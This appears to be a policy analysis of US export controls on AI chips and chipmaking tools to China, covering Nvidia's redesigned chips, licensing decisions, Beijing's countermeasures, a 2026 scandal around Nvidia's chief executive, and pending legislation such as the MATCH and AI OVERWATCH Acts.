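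Toolmakers can in some ways control access better than chip vendors can. A lithography machine is huge and hard to smuggle, and there are few buyers. It also needs spare parts, software updates and visits from the maker's engineers, so ASML keeps some power over a machine for years after the sale. Nvidia has no comparable power over a B200 after selling it. FDD Action, an advocacy group, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain."

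American toolmakers such as Applied Materials are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced chip factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, even when they could no longer sell the same equipment there. Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to end this difference.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would give US agencies 90 days to list the "key chokepoint" chipmaking tools that China and other countries of concern can't make in volume at a comparable standard, along with the factories that make advanced chips there. The agencies would ask allies to stop selling those tools anywhere in China and to require licences for servicing equipment in the listed factories. Plants in China that foreign companies already own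 and run would be exempt.

If an ally hadn't adopted equivalent controls after 240 days, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on the ally's companies. It could claim jurisdiction over a foreign machine containing any amount of controlled American content. The department could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days. The Senate's version gives allies 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*.

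The Senate's version would also have made refusal the default for servicing requests. Eastland reports that negotiators softened the servicing provisions before approving the Act for the annual defence bill in early December, so companies would need American permission but wouldn't face an outright ban. The effect depends on how many licences BIS grants.

ChinaTalk stresses that the Act would stop a future president from relaxing the controls unilaterally, as presidents can with BIS rules. But the House text expires after five years.

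The Dutch government wants Congress to drop the bill. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. Huang makes the same argument about Huawei, and Dassen's version has the same short-term weakness, since Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Critics also warn that Chinese engineers could take apart and copy the machines they already have, and that Beijing might retaliate by restricting exports of raw materials.

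The Act might have its largest effect through memory. The forecast that Huawei will make a million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM in 2028 assumes that CXMT, one of the companies the Act targets, can equip factories for 100,000 wafers a month. The list of tools could also grow. LogicFolding requires machines that bond layers of silicon together. Most of these machines are outside current export controls, and European companies make several of them.

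But Chinese companies would have months to prepare. Under the House version, an ally could delay its controls for up to 300 days after the Act became law. Chinese companies stockpiled most of a year's worth of memory for Huawei in the last few months of 2024, and they could use the delay to stockpile tools and spare parts.

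## Whether governments keep up the pressure

Chinese companies can also wait for the US government to relax its chip controls. BIS wrote most of them, so a president can relax those without a vote in Congress, and there are strong reasons to treat Nvidia leniently. *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025) reports that President Trump said in July 2025 that he had considered breaking up Nvidia to create competition. He dropped the idea after aides told him that rivals would need years to catch up. By November 2026 he saw Nvidia's stability as vital to investors and the wider economy, according to a CNN report summarised in Mint's *Inside Trump's Secret Mission to Bring Jensen Huang Back To Nvidia*.

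The US government also uses chip controls as concessions in trade negotiations. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets for cars and weapons. American negotiators have relaxed chip controls partly to maintain that supply. In November 2025, BIS suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies as part of a truce in which China postponed new limits on rare-earth exports.

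### Chips designed to fit the limits

Nvidia first responded to the controls by changing its chips. The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached two limits at once: a TPP of 4,800, and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia made versions of its best chips for China with slower links, and later a third chip with much less processing power:

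| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |

The A800 and H800 kept all the processing power of the originals. Their slower chip-to-chip links are a handicap when thousands of chips train one model together, but DeepSeek still trained V3 on H800s.

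In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to trigger a licence requirement. It also covered weaker chips that pack their processing power into a small area: those with a TPP of 2,400 and a performance density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP just under 2,400 and a large die:

performance density = TPP ÷ area in mm² = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

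The H20 had only 15% of the H100's processing power, but its memory was about 19% faster, which made it good at running trained models. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limits, she would control it "the very next day". BIS did not act until April 2025, 16 months later, when it applied limits of 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for links and 1,700 GB/s for the two combined. The H20's memory speed was nearly three times the limit. Tomás (2025), in *AI Infra Insights*, reports that some of Intel's AI processors also needed licences.

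All these redesigns were legal, and they left Chinese buyers with worse chips than Americans could get, so the limits had some effect. But a vendor can see from a fixed limit exactly what it may still sell, and BIS took a year to respond to the first two chips and about 18 months to respond to the third.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia expected the April 2025 restriction to cost it $10.5 billion in sales in the first half of its financial year, according to Trend's *Šéf Nvidie balansuje v kľúčový okamih*. Jensen Huang responded with a lobbying campaign. He met Trump at Mar-a-Lago, testified before Congress and found an ally in David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. In July he met Trump in the Oval Office, and within days the administration said it would allow H20 sales again.

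Officially, the reversal was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, though Mukherjee notes that insiders credited Huang. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also justified it by saying that the H20 was no longer Nvidia's fastest chip. Sims writes in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off* that officials also hoped to keep China reliant on American chips and slow the development of Chinese ones.

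The magnets and the lobbying explain the timing of the policy change better than Lutnick's reason does. The H20 was already far slower than Nvidia's best chips when the government restricted it in April, so his reason doesn't explain the change. Nvidia couldn't restore the supply of H20s quickly, because it had given up its production slots and making more could take nine months.

In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales to China. The arrangement was odd because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act bars fees for licence applications. At the end of that month Nvidia told investors the government still hadn't published a rule to collect the money. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December that her company was prepared to pay, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit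 advanced chip exports to China despite objections* (2025) reports.

### The H200 and the GAIN AI Act

In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill containing the GAIN AI Act, which would have required American chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The final defence bill, which congressional leaders published on 7 December, did not include the provision, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025).

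The White House had opposed the provision, and Bloomberg called its removal a win for Nvidia's lobbyists. Senator Jim Banks, who wrote the provision, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Huang had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States at the time, but told Banks he didn't recall saying so, Eastland reports.

Huang met Trump and Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2025. He told reporters that China wouldn't accept degraded chips, so Nvidia should offer "the most competitive chips we can", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Senator Mike Rounds found the discussion healthy, but his fellow Republican John Kennedy said he didn't consider Huang an objective source. The next day six senators from both parties introduced the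 SAFE Chips Act, which would have barred the government for 30 months from licensing any chip more powerful than those it already allowed.

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The White House believed this would slow China's progress, according to Semafor's *China encourages AI companies to buy domestic chips* (2025), presumably because Chinese companies would remain dependent on American hardware. People at American AI labs feared that China would use the chips to build data centres around the world and undercut them on price. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) notes that supporters of the decision argued strict licensing terms could protect national security without giving the market to Chinese chipmakers.

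The January 2026 rule made chips with a TPP below 21,000 eligible for case-by-case review, subject to a limit on memory speed. AMD's MI325X, which competes with the H200, has a TPP of 20,919. BIS seems to have chosen the limit to fit existing chips, whereas in 2022 Nvidia had adjusted its chips to meet the government's limits. In nine months the government had gone from restricting the H20 to licensing the H200, which has nearly seven times the processing power.

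Banks' office says in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the rule adopted the core principles of the GAIN AI Act. The rule does make the volume of sales to China depend on sales to American customers. But the GAIN AI Act would have been a statute, whereas BIS can change its own rule whenever the president wants.

The government takes 25% of the value of these H200 sales through a tariff, which it collects when the chips enter the United States for inspection on their way from Taiwan. The tariff avoids some of the legal problems of the 15% share. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, so the tariff might have brought in about $600 million. This is too little to matter to the federal budget. The precedent matters more, because a company or a foreign government may now reasonably expect that it can pay to have a security restriction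 loosened.

### The 880,000 licensed chips

BIS normally keeps licensing records secret. On 19 November 2026 Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish some of them. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, about 26%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

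The approvals covered 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military. The list doesn't itself forbid selling them chips. Tencent's total was 75,000 from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD, and several other buyers also had approvals for 75,000, so BIS probably capped how many chips each vendor could sell to one customer.

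If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have roughly matched Huawei's output for 2026 and exceeded Epoch AI's central estimate of all the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A government that wants to deny China compute could therefore let more through with six months of licences than with years of poor enforcement.

Nvidia replied that the licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes." Chris McGuire, the former White House official, doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. *The New York Times* found that some of the approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military.

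The newspaper also looked at how the Commerce Department handled Megaspeed. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the department's agents had spent months investigating the company when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, but they haven't shown that they did.

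None of the approved chips had reached China by 11 May 2026. The main obstacle by then was the Chinese government.

### Pressure from Beijing

China could also pressure Nvidia. In 2020 its market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, on condition that Nvidia keep supplying the Chinese market on fair and non-discriminatory terms. In December 2024, a week after Washington tightened its chip controls, the regulator opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had violated that condition. In September 2025, during trade talks, it announced that its preliminary inquiry had found a violation.

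American law barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, while China's conditions for approving its purchase of Mellanox required it to keep supplying China fairly. Nvidia could hardly satisfy both governments. A serious breach of Chinese antitrust law can bring a fine of up to 10% of a company's annual sales. But China also used its antitrust case against Nvidia to bargain with the United States. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in October 2025, the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

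China's approval of the Mellanox deal may have carried a further condition. Representative John Moolenaar says Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers about a "secret agreement" with China not to move critical technology to the United States in return for the approval. Freedom Bunker's *Watch Live* (2026) reports this as Moolenaar's account of closed-door testimony, and the claim has no independent support so far.

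China has reduced Nvidia's sales more by discouraging purchases than through its antitrust case. In August 2025, a month after Washington allowed H20 sales to China again, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. In September the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. In November the government barred foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state money, and then added Chinese AI chips to its approved list for public buyers.

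China treated the H200 similarly. According to The Indian Express, regulators withheld approval for large-scale imports, and Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong to enter mainland China. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $18 billion, far more than the $2.4 billion in licensed sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either Nvidia and its partners still owned most of the chips or the reported count is too high. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so only Beijing could still stop chips that had arrived there.

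Repeated policy changes by both the US and Chinese governments hurt Nvidia. It wrote off H20 stock when Washington banned the chip, and after Washington relented, it lost most of the Chinese market because Beijing disapproved. Huang's case for selling to China depends on Chinese companies buying, but Beijing has repeatedly stopped them.

Beijing's leverage over Nvidia is shrinking as the company sells less in China. Customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong provided 19% of its revenue in the year to January 2025 but only 8% in the quarter to July 2026. The decline also weakens Washington's leverage, because a company that expects few sales in China has less reason to accept new duties in exchange for access to that market.

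### The scandal of November 2026

On 29 October 2026, *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive. Democrats won both houses of Congress five days later. Nvidia's board opened its investigation on 8 November. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, after reports of a second affair with an Nvidia employee and while the board was reportedly preparing to remove him.

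Nvidia then made several concessions in less than three weeks. It appointed its first chairman, Harvey Jones. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. The board set up a committee on national security and export controls, and the company's security and trade compliance teams began reporting to it. Nvidia also created the executive posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, as Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports.

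Nvidia gave up little by stopping the shipments. The $2.4 billion in licensed sales was about 2% of its revenue that quarter, and Beijing was holding up imports anyway. Kress didn't explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

On the day of her announcement, Jones said the board didn't intend to bring Huang back. Trump telephoned the directors, joined a board meeting, and assigned Vice President JD Vance to lobby them over 72 hours. On 23 November, six days after its refusal, the board reinstated Huang. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump told CNBC, according to WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid*.

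The law didn't force the directors to agree. Huang owns about 3.6% of Nvidia and has no special voting shares, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026). This puts the new committee's independence in some doubt, since it belongs to a board that had just changed its mind at the president's request. Nvidia's chief security officer also now reports directly to Huang.

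Trump wrote that the country's economy needed Huang's leadership and that the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of illegal conduct by Huang, according to Gândul's *Reacția lui Donald Trump după ce Jensen Huang a fost repus*. The Justice Department was still investigating the smuggling of Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors can still follow the evidence, but the president has made his preference clear. At the hearing on 3 December, Huang said he hadn't known that Trump had a stake in Nvidia, The Straits Times reports.

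The administration kept up the pressure in other ways. BIS issued the remote-access rule just before Trump was due to meet Xi in Asia, and it blacklisted Megaspeed a week later, on the day Huang returned. Trump also told Nvidia to continue its internal review of export compliance. He seems willing to restrict Nvidia's sales as long as the company stays strong and its chief executive keeps his job.

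### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the defence bill

Congress has been trying to make the controls harder for a president to relax. The main bill is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Banks and Senator Elizabeth Warren sponsor in the Senate and Mast sponsors in the House.

The U.S. Senate's version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, would require BIS to refuse every licence to send a "restricted" chip to companies headquartered in China, Russia and certain other countries. Restricted chips would include any data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, which covers the B200 but not the H200. A chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 would be restricted at much lower levels, starting with a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia therefore couldn't get a licence for a new chip designed to fall just under the 21,000 limit, though a new chip as weak as the H20 could still qualify.

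For the weaker "covered" chips, including the H200, BIS would have to send Congress each application and proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it. It would also have to certify, among other things, that it had no information that the buyer supported China's military or intelligence services. That would be difficult if the buyer were on the Pentagon's list. The bill would cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until two weeks after the government sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race with China. It sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration would decide how long the freeze lasted.

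The bill would also give regulators some oversight. An American company could send covered chips to its own data centres in most countries without a licence if it met security standards, checked its customers, submitted to yearly audits or attestations, and kept at least half of its computing power in the United States.

The House version would let Congress block a licence by passing a joint resolution within 30 days, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds majority in both houses. Mast modelled this process on the review of foreign arms sales, and Congress has never managed to stop a sale that way.

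In January Sacks endorsed a post accusing the bill of trying to limit Trump's authority, and Mast dismissed a similar attack as Nvidia's lobbying talking points. By July the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill still included the measure. In late September Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to get the chip provisions removed or changed, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. The two companies' chief executives had sat at the head table with Trump at a state dinner for Xi a week earlier.

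Lobbying had removed the GAIN AI Act in 2025, but it didn't work this time. Sponsors from both parties cited the scandal in calling for the bills to pass. The White House contributed language on overseas data centres without endorsing the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act in the final defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act on tracking and the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools.

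Reports differ on how long the ban on the best chips would last. Eastland gives a minimum of 18 months, as Banks' office did in July, while Lau and colleagues say an updated version would make it permanent. Congress hadn't published the final text by 4 December. An 18-month ban starting in December 2026 would end in June 2028, seven months before Trump leaves office, so he could then approve sales himself. Trump says he opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so a temporary ban would mainly hold him to that position.

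Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but this one has met opposition in both chambers. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House approved its version in July by only 216 votes to 212, mainly because Democrats objected to the war with Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before for the same reason.

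On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began the process for a Senate vote on a large bill that would keep the government open after 11 December and might also include the defence bill (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Democrats want the large bill to block funding for offensive operations against Iran. Senator Kennedy thought negotiators were about 90% of the way to a deal and were waiting for the White House (Jewish Insider, 2026, *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope*). The chip provisions could therefore fail because of the dispute over Iran.

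Trump may have little choice but to sign a defence bill that reaches him, since he wants money for the military. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%. If they fail, their sponsors can try again in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, supports the restrictions.

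### Law, markets and scandal

Law has changed Nvidia's behaviour most predictably. The company redesigned its chips to fit each published limit and stopped selling the H20 without a licence after a government letter required one. But it did only what each rule required, and it lobbied to change the rules.

Investors mostly pushed in another direction. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned, and its shares rose 31.5% on the day he returned, even though members of both parties accused him of neglecting national security. Investors may still fear a large penalty, but in November they cared more about Huang's leadership than about where Nvidia's chips went.

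Scandal best explains the timing of Nvidia's concessions. The Megaspeed investigation had been public for a year, and the AI OVERWATCH Act had been in the Senate's defence bill for months, yet in September Nvidia was still lobbying against the bill's chip provisions. It changed course only after the story about its chief executive broke. The Democrats' victory came in the same fortnight, so the prospect of subpoenas from a hostile Congress may also have contributed.

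The scandal also arose partly by chance. If Huang had never had a relationship with a Megaspeed executive, the same chips might have gone to the same places with far less attention from Congress. Pressure that depends on such a scandal can fade once the hearings end, and Nvidia can ask to resume its H200 sales at any time unless Congress has changed the law.
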